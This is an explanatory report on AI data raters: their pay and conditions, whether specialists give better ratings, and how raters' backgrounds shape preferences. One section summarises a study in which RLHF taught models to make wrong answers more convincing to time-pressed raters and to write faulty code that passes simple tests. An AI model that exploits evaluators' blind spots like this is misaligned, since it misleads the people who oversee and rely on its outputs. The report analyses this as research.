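Oxford Economics emailed the survey to a random selection of Outlier's US workers, which is better than asking for volunteers on social media. But its appendix omits the number of people invited and the response rate. The 914 usable answers would represent 46% of 2,000 invitations, which is very good for a voluntary survey, but less than 2% of 50,000, in which case the respondents could be quite unlike the other workers. The appendix also doesn't specify whether the selection included people whom Outlier had suspended or who had quit. Those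 people would have had less reason to answer even if invited.

Oxford Economics asked respondents about controlling their schedules and earning on their own terms. 91% agreed that flexibility had drawn them to the work, and 94% said the same of the extra income. The published results don't include what respondents earned.

### A union's survey of American data workers

A trade union and a campaign group did ask about earnings, and their results are much bleaker. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, covers 160 US data workers, 15 of whom also gave long interviews. The union is part of the Communications Workers of America and organises people who work for Google's parent company and its suppliers. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released the findings on 30 September, about two months before Scale AI released its own.

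The median wage was $15 an hour. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly help with food and medical care. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and 22% had at some point been homeless because they couldn't afford housing.

TechEquity and AWU-CWA circulated their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on social media and through networks of workers between April and July 2025. They told respondents in the introduction that they would use the answers to inform policy and support workers' organisations. People with complaints were probably more likely to take part, just as people with plenty of tasks may have been more likely to answer Scale AI's email.

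Even so, the two groups of respondents are more alike than the reports' conclusions suggest.

| | Oxford Economics | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 914 | 160 |
| Main vendors | Scale AI (Outlier) only | Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI, WeLocalize |
| Women | 58% | 52% |
| White | about two-thirds | 80% |
| Other work | 50% had a job or business, 25% only other freelance work | 55% had at least one other job |
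| Usual weekly hours | 54% under 20 | median of 29 paid hours |
| Money | 87% used the income for living costs | 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities |

The two findings about money are compatible, because someone can value a flexible job, spend the wages on rent and still worry about next month's rent. In Scale AI's survey, 31% of respondents used the income for health or medical expenses, and 13% said they would take on debt if the work stopped. The reports differ largely because the researchers asked different questions.

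Some of the difference in pay is real, however, because the respondents had different contracts. About four fifths of those in the union's survey were employees of a vendor. The largest group, part-time employees, had a median wage of $14.60, and full-time employees had a median of $21. Outlier treats its raters as independent contractors, so the union survey's contractors are the closest match. They reported about $21. This figure comes from only 21 people, but it is a better guide to Outlier's American rates than $15. Many of the union's respondents also had jobs other than judging chatbots' answers, such as rating search results or moderating content.

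### Surveys outside the United States

For most other countries, the evidence comes from smaller or broader groups. Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, surveyed 776 people in 100 countries who found work through 16 online platforms. This work was the main source of income for 58% of them. Of those surveyed, 31% had worked without being paid and 38% had been paid late. The sample was not meant to be representative, and it included freelance designers and translators as well as people who train AI, so these percentages can't be applied to raters alone.

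*From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) surveyed 30 data annotators in Latin America, including people who worked for Outlier, Remotasks and the vendor Appen. Of those who answered, 68.8% were women, 71.4% had two or more jobs, and half were paid only sometimes or infrequently. These percentages are less precise than they look because the sample was small. With at most 30 people, 68.8% can only be 11 out of 16, so about half the group must have skipped the question about gender. Respondents also recruited one another, which tends to bring in people with similar experiences.

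Mushro argues that annotation attracts women because they can fit it around caring for relatives, but that it then makes caring harder because tasks arrive unpredictably. For example, María, a mother of two in Caracas, logs on to Remotasks at 4 a.m. because the tasks may be gone 15 minutes later. Mushro lists an annotation company, Sapien AI, as an affiliation. This makes the study less independent than the union's, though a vendor's employee has little obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's faults.

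People can value the work even if they dislike the conditions. Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues surveyed 100 crowdworkers in 16 countries for *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* and found that they took pride in their work.

### Advertised pay by skill and country

Advertisements are the easiest source of pay rates. The table collects those for writing, general and coding work.

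| Work | Vendor or recruiter | Where | Advertised rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriting | Crossing Hurdles, for Mercor | not stated | from $45 |
| Prompting and judging chatbots | Outlier | United Kingdom | $15 |
| Comparing and writing Python code | G2i | United States | $50 |
| Comparing and writing Python code | G2i | Egypt | $22.05 |
| Coding, first tier | Outlier | Egypt, Brazil, Colombia, Philippines | about $10 |

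Coding doesn't always pay more than writing. Mercor's copywriters could expect almost as much as G2i's American programmers, and Outlier offered a new rater in Britain more than a new coder in Egypt. Pay varies greatly by country, and G2i's Egyptian rate is 44% of its American rate for the same job. It also varies greatly by vendor, and an Egyptian programmer would get more than twice as much from G2i as from Outlier's first tier. These comparisons are rough because the advertisements date from different times and Outlier's higher tiers may pay much better.

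Dialect may affect pay as much as country does, so a vendor might pay two native speakers of the same language very different amounts. According to Mushro, voice recordings in European Spanish can earn over three times as much as recordings from Latin America because customers prefer the European dialect. Mushro gives no figures to support this, and recording speech is different from rating answers.

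A doctorate may raise pay only if the project needs one. A scientist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor recruited biologists but, except for one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees.

### What an hour of work actually pays

The advertised rate covers only the hours that the vendor counts. The rate for all the time worked is

actual hourly pay = advertised rate × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

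AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, a British man about to begin a PhD in literature. Outlier offered him $15 an hour to write prompts and judge the answers. He reported doing about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training in three months. Averaged over all 48 hours, his pay was at most $11.25 an hour, which was below the British minimum wage. It was probably a little lower, because Outlier paid a reduced rate when a task took longer than the time allowed.

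AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. Counting unpaid time, a language worker in Portugal estimated earning about $4 an hour, an American under $5 and someone in Germany $7. Some of these estimates may describe an unusually bad week. If the American's advertised rate was $15, for example, they would have to work more than two unpaid hours for every paid one to earn less than $5 an hour. That could easily happen during onboarding, but few people would tolerate it for long.

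A 2022 study cited by AlgorithmWatch found that workers in poorer countries were unpaid for 34% of their time on a platform. At that proportion, a rate of $15 comes to just under $10 once unpaid time is counted.

Employees also lose time waiting for tasks. In the union's survey, 66% of respondents waited at least three hours a week, and 26% waited more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would average $11.76 an hour, including the waiting time. Unpaid training was much more common among contractors (56%) than among full-time employees (10%), so it may offset part of the higher rate that Outlier's raters receive. Only 22 respondents had worked out their actual hourly pay, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period.

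The lowest earnings reported in enough detail to check come from Peru. Alejandra, a social sciences graduate who worked for Appen, told Fairwork that she aimed for $10 to $15 a day and spent six to nine hours trying to earn it. When she met her target, she earned between $1.11 and $2.50 an hour. On some days she made $1 or $3 in total.

These calculations can't be made for the jobs with the highest advertised rates, because no published survey records how many unpaid hours are worked by copywriters hired at $45 or programmers hired at $50. The gap between what specialists and generalists actually earn could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between their advertised rates.

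Scale AI's replies on pay are mostly general. Xiaote Zhu, Outlier's general manager, told AlgorithmWatch that tens of thousands of contributors had earned hundreds of millions of dollars in the previous year, and called the work a flexible way to earn extra income. From those totals, the average could be anywhere from $2,000 to $50,000 a person. Outlier didn't answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions about unpaid time. Responding to complaints about Remotasks in the Philippines, a Scale AI spokesperson quoted by Outsource Accelerator called payment delays "exceedingly rare" and the pay system "continually improving". Fairwork's 38% figure for late payments covers all 16 platforms, so it doesn't disprove the claim about delays.

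Fairwork gave NVIDIA's two vendors very different scores for fair working conditions. Translated, which supplied the non-English ratings, scored 8 out of 10 and showed that most of its workers earned at least their local minimum wage. Remotasks scored 2 and received neither of the points for pay. Fairwork gives a point only where it finds evidence, so a low score can also mean that a company provided little proof. Fairwork did not rate Outlier, and most of Translated's workers are translators, so the scores are only weak evidence of how NVIDIA's raters were treated.

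### Who can afford to stay

Low or irregular pay also affects who remains available to rate answers. Unpaid training lowers a rater's hourly earnings more when a project ends suddenly. Suppose a project requires two hours of unpaid training and then pays $15 an hour. A rater who gets 40 hours of work from it earns $14.29 for each hour spent, including training. If the developer stops the project after four hours of work, the rater earns $10 an hour, and if the project never starts, the rater earns nothing. John once spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened. Raters can't know in advance how long a project will last, so those who stay must be able to afford a few projects that pay little or nothing for their time.

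The advantage of working fast grows when a vendor pays a fixed amount for each task and sets a time limit. If judging two answers about the rolling ball paid $5 and had a 20-minute limit, a rater who picked the better-looking answer in ten minutes would earn $30 an hour. A rater who worked through the mechanics would earn $15 an hour if they took the full 20 minutes, and nothing if they needed 21, because the task would expire.

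This can happen with much longer tasks. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about tasks that expired after an hour, and about a project that paid people nothing if they couldn't make a chatbot misbehave within two hours. Other Outlier projects let people continue at a reduced rate after the time limit. More than half of the union's respondents whose jobs had target times said the targets were often too short for accurate work. A careful rater must then either hurry, which may make the ratings worse, or accept lower pay.

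AlgorithmWatch quotes Milagros Miceli, a sociologist behind the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers research their own workplaces. She says workers have come to see unpaid, unfinished tasks as normal in gig work, so they rarely think of them as wage theft. This may help explain why satisfaction surveys and calculations of hourly pay can give such different impressions of the same job.

Gaps between tasks are easier for raters with another income, such as a teacher's salary, who can ignore an empty queue for a month. Raters who depend on the income have to keep checking, and one in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that tasks announced at 1 a.m. were gone by the time the rater woke up. People who are at home all day to claim tasks may also have fewer other job options. In the union's survey, 34% of respondents had a disability, and several interviewees said that they or their colleagues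 could not easily work outside the home.

These pressures probably leave many raters who either have enough other income to tolerate the gaps or have no better option. Raters who need a steady wage and can get one elsewhere have the most reason to leave. John stopped taking tasks and began his PhD. This account of who stays is an inference, because none of the surveys followed people over time or compared those who left with those who stayed. Respondents to the union's survey had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and only 21% had stayed more than three.

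Suspensions remove people who want to keep working. Vendors had suspended 31% of the union's respondents at some point, and 88% of those suspended received no pay during the suspension. Outlier locked one worker out for three months for supposedly breaking its community guidelines, until a manager who knew the worker arranged a return. The worker concluded that an automated system had made a mistake. If so, an equally good worker who didn't know a manager might never have returned.

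Appen deactivated Alejandra's account the day after she earned $30, the most the account allowed. She says the quality of her work was between 90% and 95%. Four months later, Appen still hadn't told her why. Fairwork found that 40% of the workers it surveyed didn't know they could appeal such decisions.

Some vendors have changed their rules after discussions with Fairwork. Appen said it would qualify workers for a whole difficulty level instead of giving them an unpaid test for each project. Prolific now pays people for the assessments that screen them for studies. Remotasks said it moves workers to a second project when the first runs out of tasks, and that its fees include a base amount for time spent loading and reading a task.

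That base amount could affect the ratings as well as the wages. Raters paid only for finished tasks lose a few minutes' pay when they skip one, even if the instructions require them to skip it, as NVIDIA's sometimes did. If Remotasks pays the base amount even when raters open a task and decline it, they have less reason to guess.

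## Do specialist raters give better ratings?

Companies pay extra for scientists, programmers and published writers because they expect better ratings from them. For the question about the rolling ball, better ratings are those that are more often right, which anyone who knows the speed can check. The choice between two letters to a furniture shop has no right answer to look up, so a better rating might be one that matches the judgement of skilled writers, or of the people who will read the letter, and these groups can disagree.

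### Questions with a right answer

The cleanest test gives experts and non-experts the same items with known answers. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) did this with the word "they", asking people whether it was singular or plural in a given text. Among native English speakers on the research panel Prolific, those who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, and those who didn't were right 69.0% of the time. A group of local students with expertise in English scored 80.8%, although English was their second language.

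Claimed expertise did not help here. The paper's explanation is that Prolific's category "English language" didn't make clear to workers that it meant linguistics. Real training may have helped a good deal, but the students may also have taken more care than anonymous online workers, so knowledge may not account for the whole gap of 12 points. Still, the result gives companies a reason not to assume that native speakers are experts on their language.

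For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had chatbots write answers in a confident or hesitant tone and asked ordinary raters on Prolific to mark the errors. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The raters missed factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

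Carelessness doesn't explain this well. In a related test, Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers that belonged to a different prompt, and workers rated them lower more than 97% of the time. But the workers also rated these answers as less factually accurate, even though changing the prompt doesn't change whether a statement is true. Their general impression of an answer had apparently influenced their judgement of its facts. The same effect would favour the long, wrong answer about the ball, which is tidy and confidently worded.

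The "experts" in this study were its three authors, who knew what they were looking for. The study therefore compares careful checking with ordinary rating, and doesn't show that raters with degrees are less swayed by a confident tone.

How closely a rater's expertise fits the question also matters. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared near-experts with deep experts, whose knowledge fitted the question more closely, as judges of long research answers. Both groups kept their own answer over a model's 15 to 17% of the time, but near-experts deferred to the model's answer significantly more often. An AI judge's marks also correlated more closely with the near-experts' assessments. However, one measure of agreement between people and the model was higher for deep experts (54.7%) than for near-experts (43.3%). Still, a developer that checks its AI judge only against near-experts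 may overestimate how well the judge performs.

Expertise also stops helping when the item itself is unclear. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject specialists used written rules to classify 20 texts, 10 on which AI models had agreed most and 10 on which they had agreed least. Agreement between specialists was 93% on the first group and 60% on the second, and agreement among non-experts fell similarly. When texts are unclear, a company might gain more from rewriting its rules than from hiring better-qualified people.

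*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for models that handle images, reports a similar experience. The team recruited experts through Surge AI at $250 an hour for general questions, mathematics and 30 other subjects. Getting these experts to agree on correctness and preference was still "a significant challenge", which the team addressed partly by defining more clearly what counted as a major error.

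### Skilled raters with too little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people who had the right skills but little time. They hired 35 native English speakers with experience of reading and answering questions, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. These readers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

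The raters judged each model's output before and after RLHF. The training barely made the models more accurate, but it made their mistakes more convincing. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the two reading experiments, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

The reading results probably depended more on time than on knowledge. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 3,800 English words. The raters had three minutes to read what would take about 15 at 250 words a minute, so they had to rely on the model's argument. After RLHF, the model had become better at inventing or selecting evidence for wrong answers.

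The programmers relied on a few simple tests, and the trained model wrote faulty programs that passed them. This was partly a result of the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available. A reward model trained on human ratings might teach this habit less efficiently, but it would still learn from people who check programs in the same way.

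Wen and colleagues found that suitable skills are not enough when the rater has to hurry. But they didn't vary the time limit or compare experts with novices, so their results can't show whether a physicist with ten minutes would rate answers better than a generalist with an hour. They name the lack of raters with different abilities as a limitation.

### Raters outside their field

Some companies make the problem worse by giving raters prompts they don't understand. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Google stopped letting GlobalLogic's contractors skip specialised prompts in December 2024. Instead, they had to rate the parts they understood and note that the subject was not their field. They could skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful and required special consent forms.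 One contractor objected that the old rule had improved accuracy by passing prompts to people who knew more.

Google replied that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, according to Engadget. If Google used the ratings only to measure its models, a rater who preferred the wrong answer about the ball would not have taught Gemini to give it. But poor measurements can still do harm, because a company may use them to decide which version of a model to release.

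### Trained writers against ordinary readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) has the best comparison for writing. The researchers asked 28 people with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest American degree in creative writing, to judge pairs of short literary excerpts. In each pair, a person had written one excerpt and an AI model the other, both in the style of a famous author. The readers didn't know which was which. The researchers gave the same task to 516 college-educated readers from Prolific.

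In one version of the experiment, the models worked from instructions and a few examples. In the other, the researchers further trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt.

| AI excerpt | Question | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From instructions | Closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| From instructions | Better written? | 27% | 57% |
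| After training on the author | Closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |
| After training on the author | Better written? | 58% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues publish the percentages in the lower half, and those in the upper half are calculated from their odds ratios. Each ratio divides the odds that the AI excerpt wins by the odds that the human one wins, so it is the square of the AI excerpt's odds. The MFA readers' ratio for writing quality is 0.13, which puts the AI excerpt's odds at the square root of 0.13, or 0.36 to 1. It therefore won about 27% of the time, though the ratio is easy to misread as a preference of nearly eight to one for human writing.

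A reward model would therefore learn opposite preferences from the two groups' ratings of the first version. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the general readers' choices put the AI excerpt about 0.3 ahead on quality, while the MFA readers' choices put it about 1.0 behind. If the ratings were pooled, the two kinds of excerpt would tie when MFA readers supplied about a quarter of them.

The MFA readers also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.41 for quality in the first version, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. This could be because trained writers see something real that others miss, or because graduates of leading American writing programmes have learned the same tastes. The MFA readers may also have had an interest in the outcome, because they had written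 the human excerpts, though none of them judged their own.

Loyalty to human writers can't fully explain the MFA readers' choices, since they preferred the AI excerpts once ChatGPT had trained on the author's work. Before this training, they marked down text that a detection program could recognise as AI-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers didn't mark down such text before or after the training. They agreed so little with one another that three of them are a poor guide to what the next three would choose. Their choices are still meaningful, because the group favoured AI writing far too consistently for this to be chance.

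### Whose judgement should the data record?

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that preference data should reflect the tastes of the model's intended audience, which may be extremely broad. On this view, a company that sells a tool to novelists should use trained writers as raters, and a company whose chatbot writes letters for the public should mostly use members of the public. For the letter to the furniture shop, someone who has managed a shop would be a more useful rater than a trained writer or a member of the public.

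Trained writers may be a reasonable choice of rater even when the audience is broad. A rater sees an excerpt once, while a user may read hundreds of answers from the same chatbot. A phrase that pleases at first can become irritating with repetition, and a trained writer may recognise it as a cliché straight away. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested single excerpts, so their results can't show whether general readers would come to agree with the writers after seeing many answers.

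Experts also disagree about tone. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 judgements of conversations in which someone needed support. Their disagreements were frequent and reasonable enough that the paper concludes expert ratings should not be treated as the truth. One of the three had trained with another, so experts chosen more independently might have disagreed more.

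A developer can record which group each rating came from and train a reward model for each group, rather than picking one group. This would also show where skilled writers and the public disagree. Some of their disagreements will reflect values more than skill, so raters' qualifications can't settle them.

### What NVIDIA's agreement figures measure

Without a right answer to check against, companies often use agreement between raters as a sign of quality. NVIDIA measures it with weighted Cohen's kappa, which compares the actual differences between raters' scores with the differences that chance would produce:

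κ = 1 − (average squared difference on the same item) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing scores at random, as if raters had judged unrelated items. Kappa is 1 when the scores are identical and 0 when they are no closer than chance. Because the formula squares each difference, scores of −3 and 3 add 36 times as much to the total as scores one step apart.

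For each subset of HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a kappa and the standard deviation of the final scores, which measures how widely the scores vary. The last column is an estimate from these two figures that takes the difference expected by chance to be twice the square of the standard deviation.

| Subset | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation | Average squared difference (estimate) |
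|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.896 | 2.04 | 0.87 |
| STEM | 0.894 | 2.06 | 0.90 |
| Code | 0.897 | 1.92 | 0.76 |
| Multilingual | 0.857 | 1.70 | 0.83 |

Raters with science degrees agreed with each other no more than General raters did. Multilingual raters had the lowest kappa, but their scores were about as close to each other as the General raters' scores were. Their kappa was lower mainly because they used the ends of the scale less, so their scores would have been closer together by chance alone.

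All four figures are high partly because NVIDIA calculated them after keeping only the three closest ratings for each item. Suppose five people judge the two answers about the ball and give −2, −2, 1, 1 and 2. The average of all five is 0, a tie. The three closest are 1, 1 and 2. Their average is 1.33, which rounds to 1, so the dataset records the second answer as slightly better. Removing the two negative scores also reduces the average squared difference between raters from 7.0 to 0.67. If the two people who gave −2 were the only ones who had worked through the mechanics, the filter has removed the two best ratings.

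In an extreme case, the filter can produce perfect agreement among raters who never read the answers. If every rater tossed a coin and entered −2 for heads and 2 for tails, at least three of any five scores would match, and NVIDIA would keep three matching scores. With three or four raters, either three scores would match or the closest three would include scores four steps apart, in which case NVIDIA would drop the item. Every remaining item would have three identical scores, so kappa would be 1.

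Real raters don't choose at random, and Wang and colleagues also credit the high figures to strict recruitment and the removal of poor performers. An earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), gives a better idea of how much the process contributes. Its kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after NVIDIA and its vendor improved the process. They left out about half of all the ratings. Some of those were surely careless, but others may have reflected unusual but defensible opinions.

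### Raters who ask a chatbot

Agreement also rises when raters secretly consult the same chatbot. Suppose three raters each have an 80% chance of choosing the right answer and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. If all three instead copy a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, they will agree perfectly, but their majority vote will be right only 80% of the time. A company that compared the two groups by kappa would therefore prefer the group that copied.

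The chatbot's choices may also be biased. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, tends to favor its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. A rater who copied its choices would add that bias to data meant to record human preferences. Raters working outside their field may be especially likely to do this, since near-experts often deferred to a model's answer in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. Tight deadlines also tempt raters to rely on chatbots, as when the retail expert at Mercor turned to three of them after her target time was shortened.

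NVIDIA's vendors took several measures to stop raters using chatbots, but Wang and colleagues don't describe the measures or estimate how many raters got round them. Without that estimate, outsiders can't tell how much of the specialists' work was their own.

### Did specialists improve the reward models?

Whether a reward model learns to pick better answers is a more demanding test than agreement. Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on each subset and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two collections of paired answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model picked the better answer.

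| Trained on | Comparisons | RM-Bench overall | RM-Bench maths | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench overall | JudgeBench coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1 | 79.8 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 59.5 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 54.8 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 69.4 | 59.5 |

The STEM model judged code better than the Code model on both tests, although STEM raters had instructions to skip coding tasks. This suggests that specialists don't simply teach a reward model their own subject. On JudgeBench, the Code model, which was trained on software engineers' ratings, also did slightly worse at coding than the model trained on generalists' ratings. The published percentages fit a set of 42 questions, which makes this last gap a difference of two questions.

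Wang and colleagues offer a good explanation for the Code model's weakness. NVIDIA had asked its coding raters to consider comments and style as well as correctness, but both tests measure only correctness. The engineers' ratings may have been excellent in ways the tests don't measure.

The STEM results better support using specialists. With about a quarter as many comparisons, the STEM model matched the General one in maths and did slightly better on RM-Bench overall. But its prompts also differed, and extra comparisons may add little once a model has several thousand.

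The Multilingual model, trained on ratings by people who needed only to be fluent, had the best overall score on RM-Bench. Answer length affected its accuracy much less than that of the English model, which NVIDIA had trained on the other three subsets together. When the better answer was short, making the worse one long instead of short lowered the Multilingual model's accuracy by 6.4 points and the English model's by about 25. But the English model did better on JudgeBench, by 73.7% to 69.4%, and produced the better chatbot. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reached 87.0 on Arena Hard when trained with the English model and 69.8 when trained with the Multilingual one.

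None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the raters, because the subsets also differ in prompts and size, and partly in instructions and vendors. To find out what specialists add, NVIDIA would have to give the same pairs and instructions to specialists and generalists, then train a separate reward model on each group's choices.

Another dataset, MultiPref, comes closer to this design. As *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it, 227 crowdworkers judged answers to 5,323 prompts, and each item has four ratings from workers of different expertise. A developer could use it to train one reward model on the more expert workers' choices and another on everyone else's. *ResponseRank* used it to test whether information about how strongly a rater preferred an answer improves reward models. The time workers took was a poor guide to the strength of their preference, so a company can't safely assume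 that a quick choice is a confident one.

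## Do raters from different backgrounds prefer different answers?

Raters from different backgrounds do prefer different answers on some subjects, but people within a group usually differ from one another more than the groups do. Background seems to matter most when raters judge whether an answer is offensive, or how it handles religion, politics or family life. It probably matters least when they judge whether facts are correct or code works.

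To isolate raters' tastes, a study has to show people from different groups the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) did this for everyday questions in five countries, and *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) did it for chatbot safety in the United States. Two other large studies, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) and *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), let people choose what to talk about. This is closer to ordinary use, but if older people rate a model lower, the reason may be that they asked it different questions.

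| Study | People | Where they were from | What they judged | Same answers for each group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 15,000 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | four short answers to everyday prompts | yes, in translation |
| Aroyo and colleagues | 104 | US | the safety of a chatbot's last reply in 350 conversations | yes |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth | up to four models' answers to their own prompts | no |
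| Petrova and colleagues | 23,404 | US and UK | their own conversation with two models | no |

### Offence, politics and religion

The conversations in the DICES data came from people trying to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each rater answered 16 questions about every conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation was counted as unsafe in that rater's judgement.

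*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) includes a conversation in which a person wrote, "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 16 (70%) called this unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White raters (36%). The researchers suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the gap. The difference by gender was much smaller, with 61% of women and 55% of men calling it unsafe.

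Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so it is probably not typical. When they analysed ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 raters from the United States and India, they found no clear difference by race alone or by sex alone, but some combinations of race and sex differed. They estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem. However, dividing 252 people by race and sex leaves some very small groups.

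Age had a strong effect on ratings, but its direction is uncertain. According to the paper's text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to one chart's caption, they gave fewer "unsafe" ones.

Kirk and colleagues covered politics and religion more directly. They asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial where they lived. Participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Preferences differed even among people who asked the same question, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked.

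This study's ranking of the 21 models also changed with the participants' region. PaLM 2, an older Google model, fell four places among US participants. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa.

These jumps may be due in large part to chance. The American and British samples were meant to have at least 300 people each, which left at most about 900 for the rest of the world. When Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, the results were so noisy that any of the top ten models could easily come first.

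The subject of a conversation also affected the ranking. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and worse on others, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Refusals to answer lowered a model's score considerably. A group that raises more controversial subjects could therefore seem to dislike a cautious model just because its members received more refusals. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing only participants who had equal numbers of each type of conversation.

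### Everyday questions and the effect of age

Zhang and colleagues used 60 ordinary prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother. Participants chose among four answers. Three expressed different values, one at each end of a scale and one in between, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer.

Most of the prompts used one of two scales from the World Values Survey, where they explain many of the differences between countries. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression.

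They explained almost none of the differences between countries in this study. The spread of preferences was much the same in all five countries, and each had many people at both ends of both scales. The researchers suggest that their prompts were too ordinary to produce differences between countries, whereas the World Values Survey covers God, abortion and national pride. A country's average on moral questions may therefore be a poor guide to which holiday advice its people prefer.

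But this result excludes every choice of the default answer, and the countries differed in how often they chose it. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Translation is a more plausible cause than careless clicking. With four answers, random clicking would select the default 25% of the time, so if attentive Indians liked it as much as Americans did, about 72% of Indian choices would have to be random to produce 35%. All the answers were first written in English, and half the Indian participants read them in Hindi, so the difference may have more to do with wording than with values.

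In the study by Petrova and colleagues, preferences differed more by age than by politics or ethnicity. Participants sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers ranked 28 models for each group and compared each model's rank in the group with its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

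Two random rankings of the 28 models would differ by an average of (28² − 1) / (3 × 28), or 9.3 places per model. Age therefore changed the ranking noticeably, but the age groups still broadly agreed. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and among older people in both countries.

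Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so a slight difference in taste could move one of them several places. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and benefits commercially from evidence that characteristics such as age matter.

Older people also declared more ties (12.5%) than the youngest group (9.7%), but the question made a far bigger difference than age. Participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner and in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. A high tie rate could therefore be due to a vague question rather than an indecisive group.

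None of these studies shows directly whether some groups prefer a blunt letter to the furniture shop and others a courteous one. Kirk and colleagues found that participants as a whole gave higher scores to longer answers and to those ending with a question. But features like these, together with refusals, explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and the models had been told to write no more than 50 words.

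### Local knowledge, facts and code

A rater's background sometimes supplies knowledge rather than a taste. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, for which native speakers rated nine models' answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The questions covered local customs, manners, proverbs and things such as foods. Other native speakers rated a sample of the same answers.

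The two sets agreed closely, scoring 0.84 for Chinese culture, 0.86 for Arab culture and 0.92 for Japanese culture, where 1 is perfect agreement. Many of these questions have something close to a right answer, which locals know but outsiders may not. For example, Guo and colleagues object to a claim in earlier data that people in China commonly drink soup after the main dish, which a rater in Ohio would probably accept.

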